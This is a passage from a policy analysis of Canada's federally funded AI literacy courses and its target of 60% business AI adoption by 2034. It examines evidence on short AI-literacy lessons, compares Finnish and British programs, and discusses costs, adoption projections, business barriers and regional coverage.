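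Teaching style can affect what people think they have gained. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) compared 62 people who learned through instruction with 66 who learned through experience. Both groups rated their AI literacy higher immediately afterwards, but only the experiential group reported knowing more about their own thinking and learning. This may be a reason to prefer exercises to slides, although these results were also self-ratings.

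Confidence has some value. A retired person who has been too nervous to try a chatbot may need encouragement more than facts. But the initiative also promises to improve people's judgment, and a rise in confidence could hide a failure to do so.

### Better decisions

The Australian trial has the most encouraging result here. People who watched the animation became less willing to ask ChatGPT risky questions, such as whether their symptoms meant they should see a doctor. Their average willingness was 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.1 in the control group. They were just as willing as the control group to ask safer questions, such as what a blood test measures, which suggests that the animation didn't simply make them afraid to use ChatGPT.

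However, Ayre and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and someone with chest pain at midnight may act differently. They also made participants spend a set amount of time on the material, while people at home can close a course after two minutes.

The French study *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* observed 116 middle-school students using a chatbot to solve six science problems. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, and the other 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information. Students from the workshop accepted the poor prompts 52% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. When they accepted one, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question (59% against 28%).

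The workshop students' answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3 for the other students. Timetables decided which classes attended, so the workshop students may already have been stronger in science. The study also left out 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. Even so, the change in follow-up questions was large, and it came from a lesson shorter than Amii's student course. Students in the workshop practised judging and revising prompts in groups, which a self-paced course cannot easily copy.

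In a smaller Estonian experiment, a short lesson did not reduce students' over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong answers. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 high-school students to read either a full text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it, or just a short introduction. Those given the full text spent about four minutes reading it. The students then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, half of them wrong, and decided whether to accept each one.

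Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for students who had read only the introduction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they made the right choice about 57% of the time, compared with about 63% for the introduction-only group. Students who had read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

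This is a single, very small study, and four minutes of reading is a poor substitute for a course. Puppart and Aru also cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. Their own result is still a good reason to count both. Today's best chatbots would probably solve nearly all of these puzzles, so needless doubt does more harm now than it did when the students took part in 2024.

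The largest of these studies, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), tested brief warnings about AI and political persuasion. Across two experiments with 3,208 people, the warnings reduced a chatbot's effect on attitudes and beliefs by 48% (likely range 37% to 60%), fairly consistently across topics. The role-play tutorial that Fan and colleagues tested also made people harder to persuade, but resistance alone does not show better judgment in either study.

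The lessons that worked in minutes had narrow aims, such as avoiding risky health questions or resisting persuasion. Amii's public course covers at least five broader subjects in about 90 minutes, or less than 20 minutes each. A course many times longer than the animation will not necessarily have many times the effect.

### Whether the effects last

Most of this evidence was collected on the same day as the lesson. The Estonian students started their puzzles right after reading, and the French students had a gap of only two days. A university student who takes the course in September still needs to remember it in April if a chatbot invents a source for a final essay.

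One study, *Empowering nursing students during AI era*, did follow up after a month. It gave 1,000 Egyptian nursing students a ten-session course, and their average knowledge score rose from 15 to 30 out of 32. Their acceptance of AI also rose sharply, as the Canadian government would hope. But the study had no comparison group, and an average so close to full marks suggests that the course may have followed the questionnaire closely. Ten sessions are also a much bigger commitment than anything in the Essentials series.

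People will probably forget many of the details within months unless they use them. Those who take the student course may remember more than those who take the public course, because instructors can return to the material in class.

### What Amii has published

Amii should be well placed to fill these gaps because it has already taught AI to many people. Its launch release included many figures about its earlier programs, such as 1,132 schools reached and more than 184,000 learning kits "deployed", but no completion rates or test results.

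Some of the figures are hard to interpret. About 2,370 teachers had accessed the kits, or 78 kits per teacher. Amii may have counted one kit for each pupil. It also did not explain its total of 1.3 million learners. If that includes the 900,000 students at member institutions, most of the people Amii has "reached" may never have opened one of its courses.

As of 5 December 2026, there appeared to be no published enrolment or completion figures since the September launch, and no published plan for evaluating the courses. In November, Cole could report only the maximum numbers the government hoped to reach. This fits Linke's comment in September about having no specific metric for an AI-literate Canadian.

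Member institutions can run the student course on their own systems, so each may hold its own records of who started and finished. To get better figures, Amii would need dozens of them to share those records in the same format. It could make this a condition of membership, ideally before many more institutions join.

### Finland's course and the British program

Elements of AI, a free course from the University of Helsinki and the company now called MinnaLearn, is the best-known attempt to teach a whole country about AI. The university launched it in 2018 to train 1% of Finns. By that September, almost 90,000 people had signed up and 7,500 had finished. Many of the others had only just started, and the course takes 30 to 60 hours.

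Completion rates later improved. The French-language AI news site ActuIA reported that about 245,000 people in the European Union had started the course and 15.9% had finished it. The University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI online course now available in 22 EU countries* put the highest rates among the newer countries at 15% to 19%. These figures are old, and the course now has more than two million registered participants, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, a European Union website.

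The most recent national figures are from Czechia, where 37,288 people have enrolled and 11,498 of them, about 31%, have earned a certificate. *Interest in AI in Czechia Remains Strong*, from the organisation that runs the Czech version, also reports that seventeen universities have built the course into their teaching. This may explain part of the high rate, because students who take a course for credit have a strong reason to finish.

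Amii's courses are much shorter, so their completion rates should be higher. But these European percentages are based on the number of people who enrolled, so they cannot be applied to Canada's target of one million, which includes everyone with access.

ActuIA quoted the university's rector as saying that about 2% of Finns had completed the course, an impressive share of a whole population. In Canada, the same share would be more than 800,000 people, each spending at least 30 hours learning about AI.

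The United Kingdom has set a bigger target, to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer from the British technology department (DSIT), reported 1,001,147 completed courses by January. Enterprise Nation, a business network that has joined the program, put the total at 1.7 million by April.

These are counts of courses, so a worker who completed five may be counted five times. They also include advanced training in data science and courses that technology companies gave to their own employees. DSIT said it could not publish a breakdown because the data were commercially sensitive. Nobody outside the program can tell how many beginners it has taught, or how many of the courses would have run without it.

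The government's website for the program, the AI Skills Hub, had far fewer users. In May a member of Parliament asked how the department tracked the number of people taking courses. The minister reported 65,965 registered learners as of 24 April but did not explain how they were tracked (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That is about one registration for every 150 workers in the target, although people can also take the courses directly from the companies.

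Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, recalls a free "skills toolkit" that Britain offered during the pandemic. Its published figures counted some web hits as registrations and some three-minute views of a resource as course completions. The education department stopped publishing the data after the statistics regulator raised concerns. Patel also found that about 60% of the courses listed on Britain's new AI Skills Hub charged a fee.

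Canada can avoid most of this confusion. Its three courses are free and come from one provider, so it should be fairly easy to count the individual people who finish each one.

DSIT also estimated that its program could add more than £7.5 billion a year to the British economy. It assumed that training would raise each worker's output by 1%, then multiplied by 10 million workers. Because the estimate assumes that the training works, it isn't evidence that it does. DSIT called the estimate highly uncertain and promised to monitor the results.

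### What each learner costs

If the Canadian initiative reached one million students and 50,000 teachers, the federal contribution of $13 million would come to about $12 each. The cost for each person who finishes depends on how many do:

| Share who finish | People who finish | Federal cost for each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 1,050,000 | $12 |
| 3 in 10 | 315,000 | $41 |
| 1 in 10 | 105,000 | $124 |
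| 1 in 50 | 21,000 | $619 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The $13 million also supports the public course, so the federal cost per student or teacher should be lower than the table shows. But the table leaves out Google.org's earlier $5 million grant and the time that colleges and universities spend running the program.

Reaching even one in ten would take a lot of enrolment. If people finished at the Czech rate, about a third of the students and teachers would have to enrol. At the older European rate of 15.9%, nearly two-thirds would. The Canadian courses are shorter, so they should need fewer enrolments. If Amii met the goal it set before the federal program, to train 125,000 students a year in 2027 and 2028, the cost would fall to $52 for each student trained over those two years.

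The largest cost may be the learners' own time. For a student who could earn $20 an hour, three hours are worth $60, almost five times the $12 federal cost.

Even $124 per graduate would be good value if the course stopped that person from pasting a client's medical records into a public chatbot. But not every graduate will act differently. If one in ten made better decisions as a result, the cost would be about $1,240 per person helped. That might still be worthwhile, but it is about 100 times the $12 figure.

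### How to evaluate the courses

The student course would need a different experiment from the lottery for the public course. Member institutions could randomly assign first-year classes to take it in September or January, and test both groups in December. Every student would still get the course, and the test would show how much the September group remembered after three months.

A trial would need only about 400 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting a modest gain of a fifth of a standard deviation. Assigning whole classes instead of individual students would require more, perhaps 1,000 in each group, because students in the same class tend to resemble one another. Consortium members have more than 900,000 students in total.

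Amii could also use an existing knowledge test. Verí describes GLAT, a 20-question test of generative AI literacy validated with 355 higher education students. Scores on it predicted how well people did on tasks with AI better than their self-ratings did. For the general public, the 12-question AICOS-S would be quicker. Its norms come from 2,131 German-speaking adults, who typically got 8 questions right, so Amii would first need to check English and French versions on Canadians.

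Neither test would measure whether someone can safely supervise an AI agent, for example by limiting what it can access or stopping it when its plan goes wrong. Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers all of these skills. This gap is serious because the government has promised an agent to every post-secondary student.

The test of judgment, in which students accept or reject chatbot answers, should use answers from their own fields. Amii should update the answers each year so that they contain the mistakes current systems make, instead of the obvious mistakes older ones made.

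It would also be worth giving a third group a five-minute animation instead of the course. The short lessons in the Australian and political experiments worked surprisingly well. If the animation worked almost as well as three hours of study, Amii could offer it to far more people and keep the longer course for those who wanted it.

The most convincing sign of success would be that, months later, students offered the course accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Better test scores alone would be a smaller success, and higher confidence alone would not count as success. ISED should decide how large an improvement it wants before seeing the results.

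For each course, Amii could publish how many people had access to it, started it, finished it and passed a later test. Any comparison between students who have taken a course and students who haven't has to begin before every first-year class takes it in September, because after that there will be no untaught group.

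## Business adoption and the target of 60% by 2034

The government wants 60% of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from the 12% it cited in the strategy. Businesses may well reach 60% whether or not the free courses work, because AI use was already growing faster than the target requires. Most businesses with no plans to use AI say it is irrelevant to what they sell, and a general introduction to AI will not easily change their minds.

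### What Statistics Canada measures

The 12% comes from the Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, which Statistics Canada ran every quarter. Each spring from 2024 to 2026, the agency asked businesses whether they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) gives the latest results, based on responses from 9,251 of the 21,105 businesses and organisations randomly sampled. The survey covers only those with employees, so it excludes self-employed people who work alone.

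In spring 2026, 19.2% of businesses said they had used AI, up from 12.2% in 2025 and 6.1% in 2024. Statistics Canada published the new figure on 11 June, a week after the government launched a strategy that gave 12% as the figure for "today". That starting point was therefore a year out of date, and businesses had already covered about a seventh of the distance from 12% to 60%. The Western Standard reported that a separate survey for the Privacy Commissioner also found rapid growth, from 6% to 16% in 2025.

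In the summer surveys, Statistics Canada instead asked businesses whether they planned to use AI in the next 12 months. In the questionnaire for the *Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, third quarter of 2026* (2026), it asked this of every business, including those already using AI, so the figure for plans cannot be added to the figure for use. The 14.5% in the strategy is one of these planning figures, from summer 2025. So far, reported use has exceeded planned use. In summer 2024, 10.6% of businesses planned to use AI, and 12.2% reported using it the following spring. In summer 2025, 14.5% planned to use it, and 19.2% reported using it the following spring, although the 12-month periods for plans and use only partly overlap.

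By summer 2026, 25.2% of businesses planned to use AI and 52.7% had no plans to, according to HCAMag's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook*. That leaves about 22% unsure. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that the share planning to use AI has more than doubled since 2024.

### One chatbot or a rebuilt business

ISED writes that one in eight businesses has "formally integrated" AI into its operations, but the survey question covers any use of AI in producing goods or delivering services, formal or not. A bakery with a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours counts the same as an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around AI.

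The survey gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. Even if all of Canada's banks used AI extensively, the adoption rate would barely change. About 91% of Canadian firms have fewer than 20 employees, so small firms will largely determine whether Canada meets the target.

Chawla and Arnburg (2026), in *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications*, show that the measured adoption rate depends heavily on how much use a survey counts as adoption. They analysed answers from 314 firms to a December 2025 Bank of Canada survey, which asked how much firms used AI in producing goods or delivering services. Significant use was reported by 8% of firms and moderate use by 21%, while 29% used AI very infrequently or only in experiments and pilot projects.

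| Survey | What counts as use | Share of businesses |
|---|---|---:|
| Bank of Canada, December 2025 | Significant use in production | 8% |
| Statistics Canada, spring 2026 | Any reported use in production over the past 12 months | 19.2% |
| Bank of Canada, December 2025 | Moderate or significant use in production | 29% |
| Bank of Canada, December 2025 | Any use in production, including experiments and pilots | 58% |
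| KPMG, 2025 | Broader use of generative AI | Over 90% |

By the Bank's loosest definition, 58% of firms were already using AI before the government announced the 60% target. The Bank's sample is not representative of all businesses, because the Bank recruits firms according to each region's and industry's share of the economy, and only 41% of those in this survey had fewer than 20 employees. But the smallest firms in the sample were about as likely as the others to report moderate or significant use. The difference in answer options probably explains a good part of the gap between the Bank's figure and Statistics Canada's. An owner who tried a chatbot twice last year might answer "no" to a yes-or-no question but choose "very infrequent use" if it is an option.

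This matters for the target because Statistics Canada has discontinued the survey behind the 12%. The summer 2026 edition was the last, and Gruske's *StatCan releases final survey on Canadian businesses* attributes the decision to federal budget cuts. A new program will measure AI instead. According to Statistics Canada's *TechStat*, it will provide more detail, including how businesses use AI, what they gain from it and how it changes jobs. Its first business figures are due in 2027.

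A new questionnaire could improve the data, but it could also change the measured adoption rate by many points even if no business changed what it does. ISED has also worded the target in two ways, as "business adoption of AI" and as businesses that "will have adopted AI tools", and has not said which survey it will use to determine whether Canada has met it. Statistics Canada could solve most of this problem by asking the old question, word for word, alongside the new ones for a few years.

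### The comparison with Europe

ISED says that only about 8% of Canada's small and medium-sized businesses have adopted AI, compared with 18% in France, 26% in Germany and 29% to 42% in the leading Nordic countries.

The 8% figure for small and medium-sized businesses cannot come from the same measure as the 12% figure for all businesses. According to ISED, small and medium-sized businesses make up 99% of all Canadian businesses. If only 8% of them used AI, the figure for all businesses would be at most about 9%, even if every large company used it. The 8% must come from a different survey or year, or from a narrower definition, and the strategy does not specify which.

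The European figures appear to come from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. Eurostat's survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees. It counts a firm as using AI if the firm uses any of several AI technologies, for purposes that include marketing and administration. A firm that uses AI only to sort job applications would count in Germany but might answer "no" in Canada, where the question is about using AI to produce goods or deliver services.

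Leaving out the smallest firms would probably change Canada's figure little. In spring 2026, 19.9% of Canadian businesses with one to four employees used AI, slightly more than the average for all businesses. The figure was 27.8% for those with 100 or more, so businesses with 5 to 99 employees must have been below average. The wording of the question is more likely to make Canada look worse than it is, but measuring the effect would require asking Canadian firms the European question.

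Canada's rate of 19.2% is now slightly above the strategy's figure for France, although France's rate has probably risen since. Canada is still well below Denmark's 42%, and differences in wording seem unlikely to explain all of that gap. International figures vary as much as Canadian ones. Chawla and Arnburg cite a 2026 study in which about 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported using at least one AI technology.

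### How fast use has to grow

To reach 60% in 2034 from 12% in 2025, the share of businesses using AI would have to grow fivefold in nine years, or by an average of 19.6% a year. Although this rate is a simple way to describe the task, it is a poor basis for a forecast because constant percentage growth would eventually take the share past 100%.

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. The usual formula for this curve is the logistic, in which the natural logarithm of the odds of adoption rises by the same amount every year. If *p* is the share of businesses using AI, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The logarithm of the odds is −1.99 at 12% adoption and 0.41 at 60%, so it must rise by 2.40 in nine years, or about 0.27 a year.

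The log-odds of a business using AI rose by 0.76 between spring 2024 and spring 2025, and by 0.54 over the following year. Growth had slowed but was still twice as fast as the target requires. Starting from 19.2% in 2026, the required rise falls to 0.23 a year. The share of businesses using AI would have to grow by about five percentage points a year, compared with seven in the year to spring 2026.

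This table shows when Canada would reach 60% under different assumptions, all starting from 19.2% in spring 2026.

| Growth after spring 2026 | Date of reaching 60% |
|---|---|
| Logistic, at the 2024–25 pace | Autumn 2028 |
| Logistic, at the average pace for 2024–26 | Early 2029 |
| Logistic, at the 2025–26 pace | Autumn 2029 |
| Seven percentage points every year | Early 2032 |
| Logistic, at half the 2025–26 pace | Early 2033 |
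| Logistic, at a third of the 2025–26 pace | 2036 |

The choice of starting years moves the projected date for 60% adoption by only about a year, while a lasting slowdown could delay it by seven. The curve is fitted to only three data points, each estimated from a sample. But even if the 2025 figure were one percentage point too low and the 2026 figure one point too high, the logistic curve would reach 60% in 2031.

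The larger risk is that adoption levels off before it reaches 60%. These calculations assume that every business will eventually use AI. If only 75% ever do, the latest pace would still bring Canada to 60% in the summer of 2030.

Results for individual industries show some signs of a ceiling on AI adoption. Professional, scientific and technical firms took up AI early. Their adoption rate rose from 13.7% in 2024 to about 31% in 2025, but only to 32.4% in 2026. No industry is yet close to 60%. The highest rate is 42.3%, in information and cultural industries, while construction is at 9.2% and agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting at 4.5%. For the country to average 60%, some industries that hardly use AI now would have to use it more than the leading industries do today. One flat year in one industry could be due to sampling error, so the 2027 figures for professional firms, if they are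 comparable, will help show whether growth has slowed.

### Whether the target needs a policy

The strategy cannot have caused the growth up to spring 2026, because businesses had finished answering the survey by 6 May, before the government launched either the strategy or the courses. Older federal programs may have helped some firms, but most of the increase probably came from AI tools getting better, cheaper and easier to find.

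Some businesses will also start using AI without really deciding to. If a dentist's booking software adds an assistant that answers patients' messages, the dentist may be able to answer "yes" to the survey after a routine update. The more often this happens, the easier the target is to reach and the less useful it is as a measure of skills.

Canada could therefore meet the target with no new policy, and on recent trends it probably would. That makes the rise from 12% a misleading measure of the strategy. If half of all businesses used AI in 2030, the government could truthfully announce that adoption had quadrupled. But adoption would have reached 67% by then if the latest pace had continued along a logistic curve, and 41% at half that pace. Whether 50% was a success would depend on which forecast had been reasonable in 2026. ISED could set the baseline in advance by publishing the adoption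 rate it expects each year without the strategy.

The target also counts all businesses that use AI equally, whether or not they benefit from it, although the projected gains in output and jobs depend on those benefits. BNN Bloomberg's *AI not yielding meaningful return for nearly half of business leaders* (2026) reports that 46% of the Canadian business leaders in a survey by the accounting firm BDO were experimenting with AI without a meaningful return. In a Deloitte survey, only 23% of businesses using AI said their costs had gone down, according to Global News' *‘Not a magic wand’*. Businesses may benefit in other ways, and some of these projects are new.

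### Why businesses say they stay away

ISED based its "translation problem" on a slightly loose reading of what businesses said. The 78% figure comes from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025). Among businesses with no plans to use AI over the next year, 78.1% chose the answer that AI was "not relevant" to their goods or services. ISED's statement that these firms "don't see" how AI would help suggests that it would help them.

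The other answers were much less common. A lack of knowledge about what AI can do was the reason for 11.3%, while 8.1% worried about privacy or security, 4.7% found AI too expensive and 4.6% lacked skilled workers. The results for summer 2026 were similar, with 79.1% choosing "not relevant" and 9.9% naming a lack of knowledge.

These percentages may understate how much a lack of knowledge matters. The 2026 questionnaire separates "not relevant" from the other reasons with the word "OR", so a business that picked it apparently could not pick anything else. About 21% of businesses with no plans to use AI chose from the other reasons, and nearly half of them chose lack of knowledge. Among these businesses, which did not dismiss AI as irrelevant, it was the second most common reason, just behind privacy and security, which 10.8% of all businesses without plans chose.

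This group makes up only about 5% of all Canadian businesses, though, because the 9.9% applies only to the 52.7% with no plans. If a course persuaded all of them to use AI, and every business that was unsure decided to use it too, adoption would reach about 52%, including the 25.2% that already had plans. Adding every business held back by cost, privacy or any other specific reason would bring the total to 58%. Canada cannot reach 60% unless some businesses that now call AI irrelevant start using it.

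ISED is therefore right that relevance is the central problem. The remaining question is how many of these businesses are wrong about AI.

Some businesses that consider AI irrelevant to their work are probably mistaken. In summer 2025, about 52% of all businesses had no plans to use AI because they considered it irrelevant, and a year later about 42% did. Most firms did not start selling different things in that year, so many of them must have changed their minds, or the tools must have improved enough to become useful to them. The difference between small and large businesses also suggests that some are overlooking uses. In spring 2026, 41.4% of businesses with one to four employees called AI irrelevant, compared with 21.3% of those with 100 or more. A large company has more paperwork to automate, but it is also more likely to employ someone whose job includes looking for uses. A plumber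 with two employees also sends quotes and invoices, but may never have considered using AI for them.

Other businesses are surely right not to use AI. A small farm that sells vegetables at the roadside might find a use for it, but learning it may take more time than it saves.

The Bank of Canada's survey casts doubt on the idea that business leaders simply need an introduction to AI. About 70% of them used AI themselves in a typical week, most for less than five hours, but only 29% of their firms used it moderately or significantly in operations. Many leaders evidently know what a chatbot does but have not found a use for it in their business. Among firms with no use and no plans, a majority said AI was not useful to them, and the second most common reason was a lack of skilled staff. Chawla and Arnburg do not show whether the leaders who never use AI run the firms that have no plans for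 it. If they mostly do, a course that got those leaders started might still help.

Workers give similar answers. In Statistics Canada's first survey of AI use at work, 56% of people who did not use generative AI said it did not apply to their jobs, and a quarter of users said they used it for almost none of their tasks (Friesen, 2026, *StatCan’s first AI workforce survey*).

### Cost, privacy and skills

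In spring 2026, 13.4% of all businesses named cybersecurity or privacy as a limit on their use of AI, and 10.6% named cost. Information and cultural industries, which use AI the most, also reported the most barriers. In that sector, 30.9% of businesses named cybersecurity or privacy, 23.6% cost, 21.9% regulatory concerns and 20.9% a lack of skilled workers.

This is probably because businesses discover these problems once they try to do something serious with AI. An owner who has never considered AI for the warehouse has no reason to worry about what it would cost or where the data would go. If so, cost and expertise will matter more as adoption spreads, and lack of relevance will matter less. The Essentials courses could help with privacy, since they teach people what not to type into a public chatbot, but a clinic will not learn from them whether a particular product meets its legal duties.

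Businesses that adopt AI do not always provide training. Among those using it in spring 2026, 32.0% had trained existing employees and 21.6% had trained executives. Among those with 100 or more employees, 68.1% had trained staff, compared with 24.0% of those with one to four. Large businesses were also about four times as likely to have hired people with AI skills (32.8% compared with 8.2%). Small firms therefore have the most to gain from free outside training. They also show that a business can start using AI without training, though it may not use it well.

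### What employers can do that a course cannot

Workers can know about AI and still be unable to use it at work. For *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and office clerks, and linked the answers to official records. About half had used ChatGPT. Many workers thought it could make them more productive but said that their employer restricted it or that they needed training first.

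Humlum and Vestergaard then told randomly chosen workers what experts thought ChatGPT could do for their jobs. The information changed the workers' beliefs and their intentions to use ChatGPT, but had little effect on whether they used it. This is one of the few experiments that bear directly on the government's argument, and it suggests that persuading people of AI's value is not enough to get them to use it. However, a three-hour course with practice in writing prompts offers much more than a short message, and some of these workers had said they wanted training.

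Their second study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83% of workers used them, compared with 47% where employers did not. Encouragement also narrowed the gaps in use between groups of workers, such as men and women. Employers whose work was best suited to chatbots may have been the most likely to encourage their use, so the 36-point difference probably overstates the effect of encouragement. Even a third of that difference would be a large effect for something that can cost an employer very little.

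An accounting clerk who finishes the student course may know how AI could speed up month-end reports but not be allowed to install it. A manager's permission, a paid account and an hour to experiment might help the clerk more than another lesson. The courses could increase adoption indirectly if some people who complete them become managers, but most students who started university in September 2026 will graduate around 2030, and few will be running a business by 2034.

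The second study also gives reason not to expect too much from adoption. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations. Their data end in 2024, and AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the savings could now be much larger.

### Federal support for businesses

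The government is relying on measures other than the courses to reach 60%. ISED lists two programs of $500 million each, an assessment tool for small firms and tax measures to make investment cheaper. The two programs together have about 77 times the literacy initiative's federal funding, although half of their money is for loans.

The Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC), a federal Crown corporation that lends to entrepreneurs, launched the LIFT loan program in April 2026. Businesses can borrow between $25,000 and $2 million for AI, other software or robotics, and BDC pairs them with technology advisers, as McIntyre (2026) reports in *BDC launches programs to test Canadian AI tools in small businesses*.

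A loan helps an owner who knows what to buy or can work it out with the adviser, but it will do less for one who thinks AI is irrelevant. LIFT is also too small to raise the national adoption rate much by itself. If every loan were for the minimum, $500 million would cover 20,000 businesses. Canada has more than a million businesses with employees, so at least 400,000 more would have to start using AI to raise the rate from 19.2% to 60%. LIFT is better suited to helping a few thousand firms use AI seriously. That might be worth more to the economy than getting 400,000 firms to try a chatbot, but it would barely raise the adoption rate, which is the measure the government has chosen.

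The Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative will get $500 million to expand. Regional federal development agencies deliver it, which should help them take account of local industries. The money is for both commercialising and adopting AI, so some will go to companies that sell AI products. The strategy does not specify how much is for businesses that might use those products.

The AI Literacy and Adoption Assessment tool comes closest to addressing the translation problem. It is supposed to help small firms judge whether they are ready for AI, find practical uses, see the likely effects on their business at low risk, and connect with federal programs. In June, ISED said only that it would support the tool's development and gave no launch date. Much will depend on whether the tool can show that AI isn't worth the trouble yet for a particular business, because the owners who most need convincing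 would soon stop trusting an assessment that recommended AI to everyone.

In November, BDC added a more practical program, Mission AI. It will identify common jobs that small businesses want to automate, such as preparing quotes, processing invoices and chasing sales leads, and look for Canadian software that can do them. A panel of entrepreneurs will try the software in their own businesses and judge whether it saves time or improves results. BDC will then use the findings to help other companies adopt the software. In the bank's latest survey, 69% of small and medium-sized businesses said they rarely or never used AI.

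This seems more likely to reach the plumber than a 90-minute course, because another plumber's invoices are better evidence than a general explanation of how AI works. BDC could make the results more convincing by including some owners who think AI is irrelevant to their business, timing their work before and after they use the software, and publishing the tests in which the software didn't help.

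## Who the courses reach and who they miss

The free courses are easiest to get for students in English-speaking Canada and hardest for adults who have left school. A student at the University of Calgary can take one because the university joined the consortium. A retired bus driver in Trois-Rivières has to wait for the public course, and as of 5 December 2026 there appeared to be no public list of the organisations that would offer it.

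### Why Ottawa can offer courses but not require them

Section 93 of the Constitution Act, 1867 gives each province the exclusive power to make laws about education, and Parliament has given similar powers to the three territories. The federal government therefore cannot add AI literacy to a school curriculum or require it for college graduation. It can still spend money on education, so it pays Amii, a non-profit, to offer optional courses to institutions and individuals.

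This let the government start within months, without negotiating with thirteen provincial and territorial governments, but it makes coverage depend on many separate local decisions. A university joins the consortium when someone there submits an expression of interest and the university then signs a formal agreement with Amii. Only public institutions are eligible, according to Amii's program page. That excludes private career colleges, where many adults retrain for new jobs.

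The teachers' course avoids this problem because it is open to anyone, but language could be an obstacle for a French-speaking teacher in Gaspé. In its launch release, Amii promised French versions of the student and public courses but did not mention one for teachers.

CanCode, which will give non-profit groups $30 million to teach digital skills, also works around the provinces' control of schools. A non-profit can run a workshop in any school that invites it, without the province having to change its curriculum. ISED wants these groups to emphasize reaching underrepresented children, but a child whose teacher never asks for a workshop will probably not get one. Canada has over five million schoolchildren, so the $30 million comes to less than $6 each.

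### Where the member institutions are

All 29 founding members of the consortium were in Alberta, British Columbia, Manitoba or Ontario. Membership has since spread to Saskatchewan and the Atlantic provinces. Amii's program page listed 68 names in early December 2026, compared with the 61 institutions Amii reported at the launch.

| Region | Names on Amii's list | Share of the list | Approximate share of Canada's population |
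|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ontario | 26 | 38% | 39% |
| Alberta | 19 | 28% | 12% |
| British Columbia | 12 | 18% | 14% |
| Saskatchewan and Manitoba | 6 | 9% | 7% |
| Atlantic provinces | 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Quebec | 0 or 1 | 0–1% | 22% |
| The three territories | 0 | 0% | Under 1% |

These are counts of names, not students. The University of Toronto appears three times, once for the university itself and once for each of two suburban campuses. The University of British Columbia appears twice. The entries "AU Business" and "TRU Business" may refer to business faculties rather than whole universities.

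Alberta's large share is unsurprising, since Amii is based in Edmonton and already worked with many of the province's colleges. None of the four Atlantic members is in Newfoundland and Labrador.

### Quebec

Amii named no Quebec institutions in its September release, although more than a fifth of Canadians live in the province. The published rules don't exclude Quebec institutions, and in its launch release ISED invited post-secondary institutions "across Canada" to join.

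It is unclear whether any Quebec institution has joined since. The only candidate on Amii's list is "Concordia University", which could mean the university in Montréal or Concordia University of Edmonton. The Edmonton university's *Preparing Alberta Learners for the Future* confirms that it joined in November 2025. It has a separate entry under its full name, which suggests that the shorter entry means Montréal's, but the shorter entry could also be a duplicate. There appeared to be no announcement from the Montréal university. Quebec has at most one member, and none of its French-language colleges or universities is on the list.

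Language may be part of the reason. Amii's earlier program offered its materials only in English, so French-speaking colleges had little reason to join. French speakers in Ontario have done somewhat better. Collège Boréal in Sudbury, a founding member, was the first francophone institution to join and agreed to help adapt and share teaching resources (Education News Canada, 2025). La Cité, a French-language college in Ottawa, is now on the list too. If the lack of French materials was the main obstacle, Quebec colleges should start joining now that Amii has promised a bilingual course.

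The Quebec government has published a practical guide to help colleges and universities manage AI, as a companion to a broader framework. It has also appointed a consultative body on AI in higher education to keep people working together on the teaching and ethical questions that AI raises. Some institutions have produced their own lessons. Experts from Concordia and McGill helped create GenAI Quickstart for Students, according to Education News Canada's *Concordia launches learning modules to guide students in responsible AI use* (2025).

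A Quebec student whose university has not joined the program may still learn about AI, and a second introductory course might add little. But a guide for administrators does not teach students directly, and a student at a small college may have nothing like the Concordia module.

Amii could meet its target of one million students by adding a few more large universities in Ontario, so the target gives it little reason to recruit in Quebec. A separate target for each province would be harder to meet without Quebec.

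Amii could also let students, such as those at Université Laval, take the course without waiting for their institutions. Its pages are inconsistent about whether they already can. Working with Mila in Montréal might help too. ISED wrote in the strategy that it would draw on all three national institutes for literacy training, but Amii leads the initiative.

### Who will host the public course

Libraries and community groups matter most for people who are not students or teachers. In the strategy, ISED calls them "natural partners" for bringing AI literacy to every community, especially in rural, remote and northern regions. It does not say how much money, if any, they will get.

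Neither launch release named a partner organisation, although Amii had planned to start offering the course through partners on 4 December. Partners may have signed up without an announcement. In its survey *National AI Literacy Initiative*, the Montréal non-profit Digital Moment asked community organisations how the program should reach people and offered to pass their views to the federal government. It would be useful to publish the answers.

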